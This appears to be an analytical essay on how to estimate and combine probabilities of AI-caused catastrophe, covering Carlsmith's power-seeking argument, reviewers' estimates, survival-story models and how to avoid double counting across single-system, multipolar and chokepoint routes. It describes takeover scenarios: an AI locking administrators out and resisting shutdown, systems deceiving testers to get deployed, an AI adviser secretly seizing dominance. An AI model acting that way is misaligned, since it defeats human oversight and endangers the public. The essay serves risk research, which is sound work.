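The Edison example is weak evidence about an emergency, since the government was proposing a tribute and faced no threat. According to the essay, a coordinated response depends on shared belief in the danger. An AI that closed hospitals and ports would do much to create that belief, and Carlsmith's hope depends on such incidents. The essay's argument is stronger for an AI that runs the grid well for years and gives most people no reason to want it removed.

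Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic damage. In eight of the 12, people could eventually contain the harm, though perhaps with heavy losses. In one of these, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists as people take the systems offline. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and recovery is slow. The other four scenarios end in human extinction.

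The 12 scenarios are stories that researchers chose to write, so they do not show that people would recover two times out of three. The method also makes some permanent losses hard to see. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study and used the same estimate of economic damage to measure both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop. A lasting loss of control over a grid that still delivered cheap electricity would cause little economic damage, so it would score low on both measures.

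Rebuilding after a worldwide collapse is a separate problem. Denkenberger and colleagues asked people at a 2018 effective altruism conference how much of its long-term potential humanity would lose if industry failed everywhere, whatever the cause. The average answer was 16%. A second model, with figures from Sandberg, gave 7%. Half the poll's respondents chose the range from 10% to 100%, which the researchers recorded as 30%, so someone who expected a total loss raised the average no more than someone who expected to lose a third.

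These percentages are expected losses, not probabilities of catastrophe. A 16% loss could mean a 16% chance of losing everything, or a future that is certain to be 16% worse. Denkenberger and colleagues thought that the loss of industry was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but gave reasons why civilisation might not recover. Earlier generations have used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals, though landfills would still contain minerals. The future climate may be less stable than it has been over the past 10,000 years, and survivors might lose technical knowledge. If recovery took long enough, an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could drive a weakened humanity extinct.

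All of this assumes that industry has already failed everywhere, but control of a chokepoint might never cause that. If a forecaster thought that AI control of a chokepoint had a 30% chance of leading to worldwide collapse, and that humanity had a 10% chance of never recovering from such a collapse, the chance of catastrophe by this path would be 3% once AI had gained control. With the earlier 15% for chokepoint control, this adds less than half a percentage point to the total. A forecaster who keeps the 10% from the earlier example must think that collapse is more likely, that recovery is harder, or that the loss could become permanent in other ways.

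Long dependence on AI is one reason recovery might be harder. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that people who rely on AI for too long could lose survival skills, control over infrastructure, or the ability to decide together to switch the AI off. For example, people who took back a power grid after a week would still have engineers who knew how to run it, but they might no longer have them after fifty years.

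The AI could also use the time to gain more power. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argued that once humans lose control they will probably never regain it, and that an AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. This argument is more convincing for a dominant AI than for one that holds a few chokepoints while people still run governments and armies. But Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would have a reason and continuing opportunities to gain more power. If it ended human control that way, the catastrophe would usually count under the single-system or multipolar route, with chokepoint control as a step towards it.

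## Estimates that count one AI or many

Some estimates don't require a single AI to take over. The main example is in Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe. His estimate includes such futures whether they involve one AI or many.

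### Carlsmith's six conditions

The estimate concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. They don't have to be better than humans at everything, so an APS system could be far less capable than the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument.

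Carlsmith's argument has six conditions. In the table, each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, and the last column shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures meet every condition up to that row.

| Condition, by 2070 | Probability | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
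| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

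The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

On the condition about difficulty, Carlsmith expected developers to have trouble building systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, because they choose systems by their behavior and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. A dangerous system would also have to look good enough to deploy, which could happen if it deceived its testers or if its developers were overconfident or afraid of falling behind competitors.

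A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to respond, but he was pessimistic about international coordination, partly because of the world's record on climate change. He gave only a 40% chance that power-seeking on this scale would go on to disempower nearly everyone, since that much damage is still very far from the end of human control.

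Carlsmith gives the last condition a 95% probability, so it lowers his total only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's draft, gave the condition 50%. He thought that AIs that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from the intended ones, and that their values might even be better than human values. Using his 50% would make Carlsmith's total 2.7%.

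In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%, without giving new figures for the conditions. Treating the first condition as certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise the total only to 7.9%, so he had presumably become more worried about at least one of the later conditions too. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first condition certain, but accepts his other original figures, would also get 7.9%.

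When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end figures for the conditions, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A chain of six conditions easily produces a range this wide. If each had a probability of 46%, the product would be about 1%, and if each had 86%, about 40%. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, because specific visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He tried to allow for both in his figures but found this difficult.

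### One system or many, with any kind of takeoff

Carlsmith had met people who assumed that the risk depends on a dramatic takeoff, perhaps because earlier writing concentrated on that case. He distinguishes five versions:

- a fast takeoff, as in Bostrom's argument;
- a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI reaches a much higher and riskier level of capability far sooner than past trends would have predicted;
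- a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that growth becomes explosive for a time;
- recursive self-improvement, in which one system repeatedly improves itself.

Any of the five can happen without the others. For instance, progress could be fast but still follow earlier trends, with several developers staying level. Only a concentrated takeoff is defined as one actor getting far ahead. Carlsmith thinks these differences can matter a good deal to the risk, but his argument assumes none of the five.

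Carlsmith writes that the key risk is nearly all humans permanently losing power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". His condition about disempowerment therefore concerns the combined effect of all the power-seeking. He adds that knowing whether a takeoff would lead to one dominant AI would not settle how much risk there is. He thinks humans would be in a tenuous position after any kind of takeoff if nearly all the most capable APS systems sought power in unintended ways and these systems also drove most scientific and economic growth.

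Very different scenarios can therefore meet the same six conditions. Sotala's AI adviser, which secretly makes its company dominant, could meet them, and so could Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well only until a crisis. Wei Dai's path from many AI-run companies to one dominant AI would also meet them if the AIs had sought that power in ways nobody intended. A forecaster who uses these conditions doesn't have to decide whether to count a million copies of one system as one AI or many.

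Adding a separate term for these multipolar futures would be a mistake. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% and gives 2% to futures in which many power-seeking AIs, none of them dominant, cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. If those futures meet the six conditions, they are already among the 51 in the table, so the total stays at 5% instead of rising to 7%. Carlsmith does not break his total down by route.

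An argument about many AIs can still change the total by changing the probability of one condition. If a reader thinks humans would find it harder to regain control from many AIs than Carlsmith assumed, they might raise the 40% for disempowerment to 50%, which would bring the total to 6.4%. Aschenbrenner lowered the same figure to 20%, partly because he expected misbehaving AIs to be easier to correct in a multipolar world.

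Readers also can't tell from the wording of a chain which route a forecaster has in mind. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI estimated the three conditions of a shorter version of the argument. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to dangerous ones being much easier to build, and 95% to deployed ones causing an existential catastrophe, for a product of 77%. Soares wrote that much of his thinking revolves around decisive strategic advantage, and contrasted an AI that makes money on the stock market with one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. Most of his 77% is therefore probably on the single-system route. But the conditions also cover a takeover by thousands of AIs, and someone who expected only that could give the same three figures.

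A broader outcome also does not guarantee a higher estimate when the estimates come from different people. The 25% that Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy calculated covers only AI with a decisive strategic advantage, yet it is about five times Carlsmith's 5%. In their model, someone is certain to build a self-improving AI, whereas Carlsmith's first two conditions alone reduce his probability by almost half.

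### What the total leaves out

Even for power-seeking AI before 2070, Carlsmith's total omits futures in which one of his conditions fails and the catastrophe happens anyway. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, researchers might build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of the APS properties might still seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, raising the total to 6% or 7%, but he called this adjustment especially unprincipled. He kept it small because he thought the conditions captured his main uncertainties fairly well. If he learned that one of them was false, he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century.

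Soares also thought that his 77% was too low, partly because of futures outside the conditions. When Carlsmith asked which ones, Soares mainly mentioned accidental deployment, along with surprising ways in which some clause might turn out false. In most of these cases, a power-seeking AI still causes the catastrophe, but people come to build or deploy it in a different way. The cases could involve one AI or many, so we can learn little from them about how much of the risk comes from the multipolar route.

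Carlsmith's three-condition version leaves out the condition about incentives, so it can include some of the missing futures, such as one in which a system is built from curiosity. Every future that meets the six conditions also meets these three, so the shorter version should give at least as high a total. But his figures for it, 65%, 35% and 20%, multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from the six conditions. Carlsmith rounds both to 5% and regards small differences as noise. That is reasonable, but it means his figures are too rough for a comparison of the two versions to measure futures that add only a percentage point or two.

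That percentage point or two covers only misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, such as a dictatorship made permanent by obedient machines. He also excludes those caused by misaligned AI that does not seek power, and he gives no figure for either kind. He does not count people as disempowered if they cannot remove misbehaving AIs but reach a compromise and keep a share of power. The total also leaves out catastrophes after 2070, and he expected a later deadline to raise it.

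Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, so it excludes some of those that involve many AIs. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI might be obedient. No AI would then have sought power in an unintended way, so Carlsmith's fourth condition would not be met. A forecaster could therefore add the probability of this outcome to Carlsmith's estimate without double counting.

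The forecaster would first have to remove the overlap, because some AIs might seek power for themselves during the gradual process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assigns a 3% probability to existential catastrophe through gradual disempowerment by 2070 and thinks all six conditions would hold in two-thirds of those futures. Carlsmith's 5% total already includes two of those three percentage points, so the sum is 6% instead of 8%.

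### What the reviewers' figures measure

Open Philanthropy asked people to review Carlsmith's draft, and twelve of the reviews are public. Most reviewers gave probabilities for the conditions and an overall figure that did not have to equal their product. In principle, the difference between the overall figure and the product could show how much risk the conditions miss. Two reviewers, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave overall figures that differ clearly from the product.

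| Condition | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 77% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 30% |
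| Broader figure | 6–7% | 65% | 35–40% |

Kokotajlo's gap is 21 percentage points, mostly for reasons other than missing routes. In the online discussion *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy, the idea that splitting a claim into many conditions tends to make the total too low. On that view, the 44% is too low even for the futures that the conditions describe.

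Some of the 21 points may still come from other futures. Carlsmith lists, among the problems with long arguments, that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, and writers on the multiple-stage fallacy often have this in mind too. Kokotajlo also argued for giving at least a little weight to pessimists' views, which could raise an estimate without adding a new route to catastrophe. It would therefore be wrong to treat his gap as a measure of what Carlsmith left out, and worse to add it to Carlsmith's 5%.

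Lifland's two figures suit this purpose better. He gave a 30% chance to existential catastrophe in futures that meet all six conditions and 35% to 40% to any existential catastrophe from AI. The difference is 5 to 10 percentage points, or between a seventh and a quarter of his broader total. He thought the conditions missed some futures, such as those in which people deploy systems that do not look attractive to deploy. His broader figure would also include misuse and gradual disempowerment without power-seeking. He did not say how much each contributes, so the difference is only an upper limit on what multipolar futures outside the conditions add to his total.

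Carlsmith's percentage point or two is a similar share of his broader total, about 16% to 28%, although it covers fewer kinds of catastrophe. Two people's rough guesses are not much evidence, but neither thought most of the risk lay outside the conditions.

Most of the other reviewers' overall figures match the products of their separate probabilities. Neel Nanda's six probabilities multiply to 9.0% and his overall figure is 9%, while Christian Tarsney's multiply to 3.5%, the same as his overall figure. These matches don't show whether the reviewers thought that nothing important was missing, because they may just have multiplied. Ben Garfinkel's overall figure of 0.4% also equals his product, but he wrote in the same discussion that the result surprised him a little and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Like Kokotajlo, he suspected that having so many conditions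 had lowered the number.

The reviewers' disagreements about the conditions change the estimate much more than switching between Lifland's two figures does. Their overall estimates range from David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%. Thorstad gave only 0.1% to the condition about difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Carlsmith and Kokotajlo both took the argument seriously, but their disagreement about disempowerment alone changes the total by a factor of 2.4. Lifland's broader figure is at most 1.3 times his narrower one.

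### Multiplying the chances that survival fails

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approached the problem from the other side. They described four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to such AI.
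- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four failure probabilities, each calculated given that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

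Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five imaginary forecasters, who give these chances that each safeguard works:

| Safeguard | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
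| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. They also consider someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance, and report a range of about 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, because 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.316. (Five safeguards would give 24%.)

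The imaginary forecasters mainly show how much the total depends on the inputs, since the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. But Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save humanity still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving. To bring the risk down to 5%, that person must also be 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if such AI arrives, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

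They argue against such confidence by raising a separate problem for each safeguard. A technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years, and even without superintelligence, AI might become dangerous if millions of human-level systems ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among parties that each stand to gain from continuing. AIs with harmless final goals could still compete with people for resources or resist human control. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, so small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 63%.

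This last argument depends heavily on the long time frame and assumes that the annual risk does not keep shrinking. Cappelen and colleagues consider that AI may make safety improve faster than danger grows, but they expect the balance to fluctuate, with new capabilities sometimes arriving before anyone can control them.

Cappelen and colleagues deliberately do not estimate the relative likelihood of the ways AI could destroy humanity, such as military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Their totals cover all of these routes, so adding a separate term for multipolar catastrophe would count some of the risk twice. The totals also include misuse, which Carlsmith leaves out, since their technical plateau scenario requires that AI never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists.

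Survival scenarios can also involve many AIs. Cappelen and colleagues mention a future in which several misaligned AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are in stable conflict with one another. They treat this as an extreme case of oversight and doubt that it would last, for the same reason they expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate. A forecaster who thinks rivalry would protect people should give oversight a higher chance of working.

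Cappelen and colleagues' 5% does not corroborate Carlsmith's 5%, because the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Theirs covers thousands of years, while his stops at 2070. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AIs hold political power but leave people considerable personal freedom. Carlsmith would count that world as disempowerment if people had lost power permanently and the AIs had taken it in unintended ways, and he thought such disempowerment would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

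The arithmetic is the same in both approaches, since giving a safeguard a 40% chance of working is the same as giving a 60% chance to the premise that it fails. Cappelen and colleagues similarly point out that denying any one of the premises in Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) gives a way for humanity to survive.

Carlsmith's total, however, is too low if he overlooked a way for catastrophe to happen, while Cappelen and colleagues' is too high if they overlooked a way for humanity to survive. They suggest that readers could add a fifth safeguard to cover other survival stories. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

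The survival approach covers every route to catastrophe only if the forecaster's probabilities account for all of them. A forecaster who asks only whether powerful AIs would want to kill people might give alignment a 50% chance of working. That figure would ignore futures in which obedient AIs leave people alive but gradually deprive them of any meaningful choice, which Cappelen and colleagues count as destruction. If including those futures lowers alignment's chance of working to 40%, and the other three safeguards stay at 50%, the estimated probability of destruction should be 7.5% instead of 6.25%.

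## How to add routes without counting a catastrophe twice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 10% to the single-system route, 8% to the multipolar route and 5% to the chokepoint route, all by 2100. The probability of at least one route equals their sum, 23%, only if no future contains two of them.

### The highest and lowest possible totals

For two routes A and B, the correct total is

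P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Subtracting the overlap removes the second count of any future that contains both routes. If 100 of 1,000 imagined futures contain the single-system route, 80 contain the multipolar route and 30 contain both, then 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 contain at least one. The total is 15%, rather than the 18% that simple addition gives. Mathematicians call this rule inclusion-exclusion. With three routes, the forecaster subtracts the overlap between each pair and then adds back the futures that contain all three, because the subtractions have removed them completely.

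Forecasters rarely say how much their routes overlap, but the total must be at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of all of them (or 100%, if the sum is larger). In the example, the total ranges from 10%, if every multipolar or chokepoint future is also a single-system future, to 23%, if none of the routes overlap.

Many people choose a figure within this range by assuming that the routes are independent, which means that the occurrence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Humanity then has to escape each route separately, and the total is

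1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.213

or 21.3%. That is close to the sum, because unlikely events rarely coincide if they are independent. Someone who assumes independence to avoid double counting has therefore corrected for less than two percentage points of overlap, when the true overlap could be as high as 13.

The forecaster also has to decide what the 8% for the multipolar route means. Statisticians call causes of the same outcome "competing risks" when the first to occur prevents the others from being observed. If one AI kills everyone in 2060, nobody will find out whether many AIs would have disempowered humanity in 2080. The 8% could be the chance that the multipolar route would end human control if nothing else did so first, or the chance that it will do so first. If all three figures have the second meaning, they cannot overlap, and 23% is correct.

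### Why the routes are not independent

All three routes need someone to build very capable AI, and most versions of them also need alignment to fail. Every route becomes more likely if both conditions hold, and most of the risk on every route disappears if either one doesn't.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same problem in models of narrower risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting the assumption is difficult because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. Estimates of these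 relationships can also be so uncertain that adding them doesn't improve the model.

If events tend to happen together, treating them as independent underestimates the chance that every step in a chain happens and overestimates the chance that at least one of several routes does. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together. The chance of both is 50%, but multiplying gives 25%. The chance of at least one is also 50%, but the formula for independent events gives 75%. A forecaster who assumes independence everywhere may therefore underestimate each route's probability and then err in the other direction when combining the routes, with no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

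### Estimating the shared premises once

The rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies its method to cyberattacks, is to calculate the probability of steps shared by several paths directly, instead of combining the totals for each path.

The rule changes the invented example a good deal. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance to someone building very capable AI by 2100 and a 40% chance to alignment failing if they do. If both happen, the single-system route has a 50% chance, the multipolar route 40% and the chokepoint route 25%. Multiplying out each full chain gives the original figures:

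- single-system: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- multipolar: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08
- chokepoint: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05

Out of 1,000 futures, only 200 meet the two shared premises. Adding the chains' probabilities would mean 230 of those 200 futures end in catastrophe, which is impossible. The total cannot be more than 20%, however the routes overlap.

To get a single figure, the forecaster can go through the 200 futures one route at a time. The single-system route occurs in 100 of them. If the multipolar route is still 40% likely in the other 100, it adds 40 more, which leaves 60. If the chokepoint route is still 25% likely in those 60, it adds another 15. At least one route therefore occurs in 155 futures, or 15.5% of the full 1,000.

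| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Add the three full chains | 23% |
| Treat the three full chains as independent | 21.3% |
| Estimate the shared premises once, then treat the routes as independent | 15.5% |

The 15.5% still assumes that the routes are independent within the 200 futures. They might share other causes, such as weak governments, which would make them coincide more often and bring the total closer to 10%. Or they might tend to exclude one another, because AIs of similar strength could stop any one AI from dominating. That would bring the total closer to 20%.

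Separating the shared premises also shows how much different precautions would help. Barrett and Baum list several, including more AI safety research and using some AIs to stop others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If safety research cut the chance that alignment fails from 40% to 20%, every route would become half as likely, and the total would fall from 15.5% to about 7.8%. If instead AIs policing one another cut the chance of the single-system route, given the shared premises, from 50% to 25%, that route's probability would fall by five percentage points. The total would fall only to about 13.3%, because in some cases where this prevented a single AI from taking over, another route would still lead to catastrophe.

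A published formula by two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, uses shared premises in this way. It has four probabilities:

- p₁: AI arrives that can do all economically valuable work better than people;
- p₂: if so, AI takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere;
- p₃: if so, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
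- p₄: if its goals are good at first, they later turn out to be harmful and the AI does not correct them.

The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Both terms begin with the same two premises. The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second term to AIs whose goals were good at first, so no future is counted in both. If every probability is 50%, the terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. Without the factor, the total would be 25%.

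Growiec and Prettner offer the 19% only as an illustration, and knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. Very different inputs can give almost the same total, such as 19.5% when p₁ is 100%, p₂ and p₃ are 30% and p₄ is 50%. The formula assumes that a takeover always ends in catastrophe if the AI's goals are bad or become bad, and that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and misuse could add to the risk.

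A world of many AIs doesn't require a separate term in the formula. Growiec and Prettner think that even if several very capable AIs appear together, one may eventually dominate, because software is easy to copy and small differences in ability would compound. They expect a lasting balance of power between AIs to be bad for humans too. Their second premise can cover either case, so adding a multipolar probability to their total would usually count some futures twice.

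### When many AIs compete and one wins

Some futures are hard to assign to a route, such as Wei Dai's scenario, in which many AI-run companies gradually give way to one dominant AI. A forecaster can avoid counting these futures twice by defining the routes so they don't overlap, or by assigning each future to the first event that made catastrophe unavoidable.

Yes-or-no questions reliably keep categories separate. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) used them to sort large-scale harms from AI into six types. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If not, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". If so, they then ask whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm, whether they intended it and whether they were acting for a state. Each harm ends up in exactly one type. Critch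 and Russell note that this alone doesn't make a classification useful, since one could also sort harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

The single-system and multipolar routes could be separated by asking whether any AI gains a decisive strategic advantage by 2100. If one does, any resulting catastrophe belongs to the single-system route, even if dozens of AIs competed beforehand. If none does, a catastrophe caused by many AIs belongs to the multipolar route. Wei Dai's scenario would be a single-system catastrophe under this rule.

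Assigning futures by the first unavoidable event can give a different answer. In Critch and Russell's "production web" story, software takes over managing companies, and firms that keep human workers can't compete. Automated mines, builders, power suppliers, freight companies and factories come to trade mainly with one another and need nothing from outside. For years they supply people with cheap goods. Then the companies' activities slowly become harmful, and by the time people agree on this, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

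Suppose one company's AI later defeated all the others. Under the first-event rule, this would still be a multipolar catastrophe, because humans had already lost any chance to regain control before the winner emerged. But if one AI had won while people could still have shut the companies down, its victory would have been the decisive event, and the catastrophe would count under the single-system route.

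In the table, 110 of 1,000 imagined futures end in a permanent loss of human control. (The numbers are invented, and the chokepoint route is left out for simplicity.)

| Future | Number | Route if sorted by whether one AI ever dominates | Route if sorted by first unavoidable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI gets far ahead and ends human control | 50 | Single-system | Single-system |
| AIs compete under human control, then one wins and ends it | 10 | Single-system | Single-system |
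| Many AIs end human control, then one beats the rest | 20 | Single-system | Multipolar |
| Many AIs end human control and none ever dominates | 30 | Multipolar | Multipolar |

Out of 1,000 futures, sorting by dominance gives 80 single-system catastrophes and 30 multipolar ones, while sorting by first event gives 60 and 50. The total is 11% either way. But a reader who mixed the rules, taking 8% for the single-system route from a paper that sorts by dominance and 5% for the multipolar route from one that sorts by first event, would get 13% and count 20 futures twice.

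The dominance rule is easier to apply, but its results depend on the forecast's deadline. If many AIs disempower humanity in 2080 and one of them comes to dominate the others in 2110, the catastrophe counts as multipolar in a forecast to 2100 and as single-system in a forecast to 2150. The first-event rule is more useful for deciding what to prevent. In the 20 disputed futures, humans lose control before one AI dominates the others, so preventing that dominance would not restore human control.

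The main weakness of the first-event rule is that it can be hard to say when a catastrophe became unavoidable. The people in Critch and Russell's story hardly notice the turning point. In the story's best case, people manage to shut the companies down, though doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In that version, the catastrophe was still avoidable after people had come to depend on the companies. A forecaster could choose a threshold, such as the moment when the chance of regaining control falls below 1%. Forecasters would still often disagree about the date, but each could count every future only once.

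### Catastrophes with and without an earlier disaster

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed a division that doesn't depend on the number of AIs. They ask whether a future includes a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, such as a worldwide breakdown of infrastructure. Such a disaster may or may not lead to one of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. If E is at least one of these outcomes and S is the civilisation-scale disaster, then

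P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S) + P(E and not S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster has a 20% chance and leads to a permanent outcome 30% of the time. The first term is then 6%. If another 4% of futures end in a permanent outcome without any such disaster, the total is 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates for these quantities. They stress that leaving out the last term means assuming its probability is zero. Gradual disempowerment is their main example of what that term might include.

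Both terms can include futures with one dominant AI and futures with many. The second term would include an AI adviser quietly taking control of the world, and the first would include a war between AIs that ended in human extinction. A forecaster who has already estimated both terms should not add anything for the multipolar route.

The first term also includes futures in which the disaster had little to do with the permanent loss. People might recover from a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and then lose control gradually for unrelated reasons. The formula counts that future correctly, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't show that the disaster caused the permanent loss.

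They also warn against multiplying separate chances of survival. Suppose that after a disaster humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence. Multiplying these gives 0.504, which suggests about a 50% chance that at least one of the three outcomes happens. But the outcomes overlap, because extinction also ends civilisation and human influence. If every collapse also means a permanent loss of influence, the 30% chance of losing influence already includes all three outcomes, so the correct figure is 30%. If the outcomes never overlapped, it would be 60%. The three survival chances alone don't determine where in that range the answer lies.

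The probability of a permanent outcome after a disaster can also be misleading by itself. In the example, 200 of 1,000 futures contain a disaster, and 60 of those end in permanent loss. Suppose better safeguards prevent 100 of the disasters, only ten of which would have led to permanent loss. Of the 100 disasters that remain, 50 still lead to permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss after a disaster rises from 30% to 50%, even though the safeguards reduce the first term from 6% to 5%.

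### Errors to look for in a published total

The most obvious error is counting overlapping futures more than once. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks, has many overlapping entries, so adding up a probability for each entry would give too high a total. One quick test is to compare the total with the probability of any premise that all the routes share, as with the 23% and 20% above. A total that passes could still contain overlaps, so it also helps to check where the author counts futures in which many AIs compete and one wins.

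Leaving out routes has the opposite effect and makes the total too low. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. That is true only if the scenarios don't overlap or the author has corrected for the overlap. A total that leaves out some routes and double-counts others could be too high or too low.

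Another error is to take a conditional probability from one chain and use it in another. The 80% chance of catastrophe under a dominant AI, for instance, did not apply to futures in which AI controlled only a chokepoint. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment applies only if his earlier conditions hold, so someone modelling gradual disempowerment by obedient AIs can't use it. Growiec and Prettner's p₄ covers only AIs whose goals were good at first. A figure for how often AIs in general resist correction would also reflect AIs with bad goals, so it might be much too high for p₄.

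Forecasters can also make a mistake with a catch-all, an allowance for unlisted causes that engineers call a "leak" term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes such terms as important but sets them to zero for simplicity, so its models omit any path the modellers did not think of. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" type is partly a catch-all, since they describe it as a hedge against gaps in the other five types.

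When a forecaster lists a route separately, its probability has to come out of the catch-all. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the single-system route and 3% to everything else, with two of those three points for a vague idea that many AIs might push humans aside. After studying this multipolar route, the forecaster gives it 4%. The new total should be 10% + 4% + 1% = 15%. Keeping the whole 3% would give 17% and count the same worry twice. The total still rises from 13% to 15%, but only because the forecaster now thinks the multipolar route is twice as likely as before.

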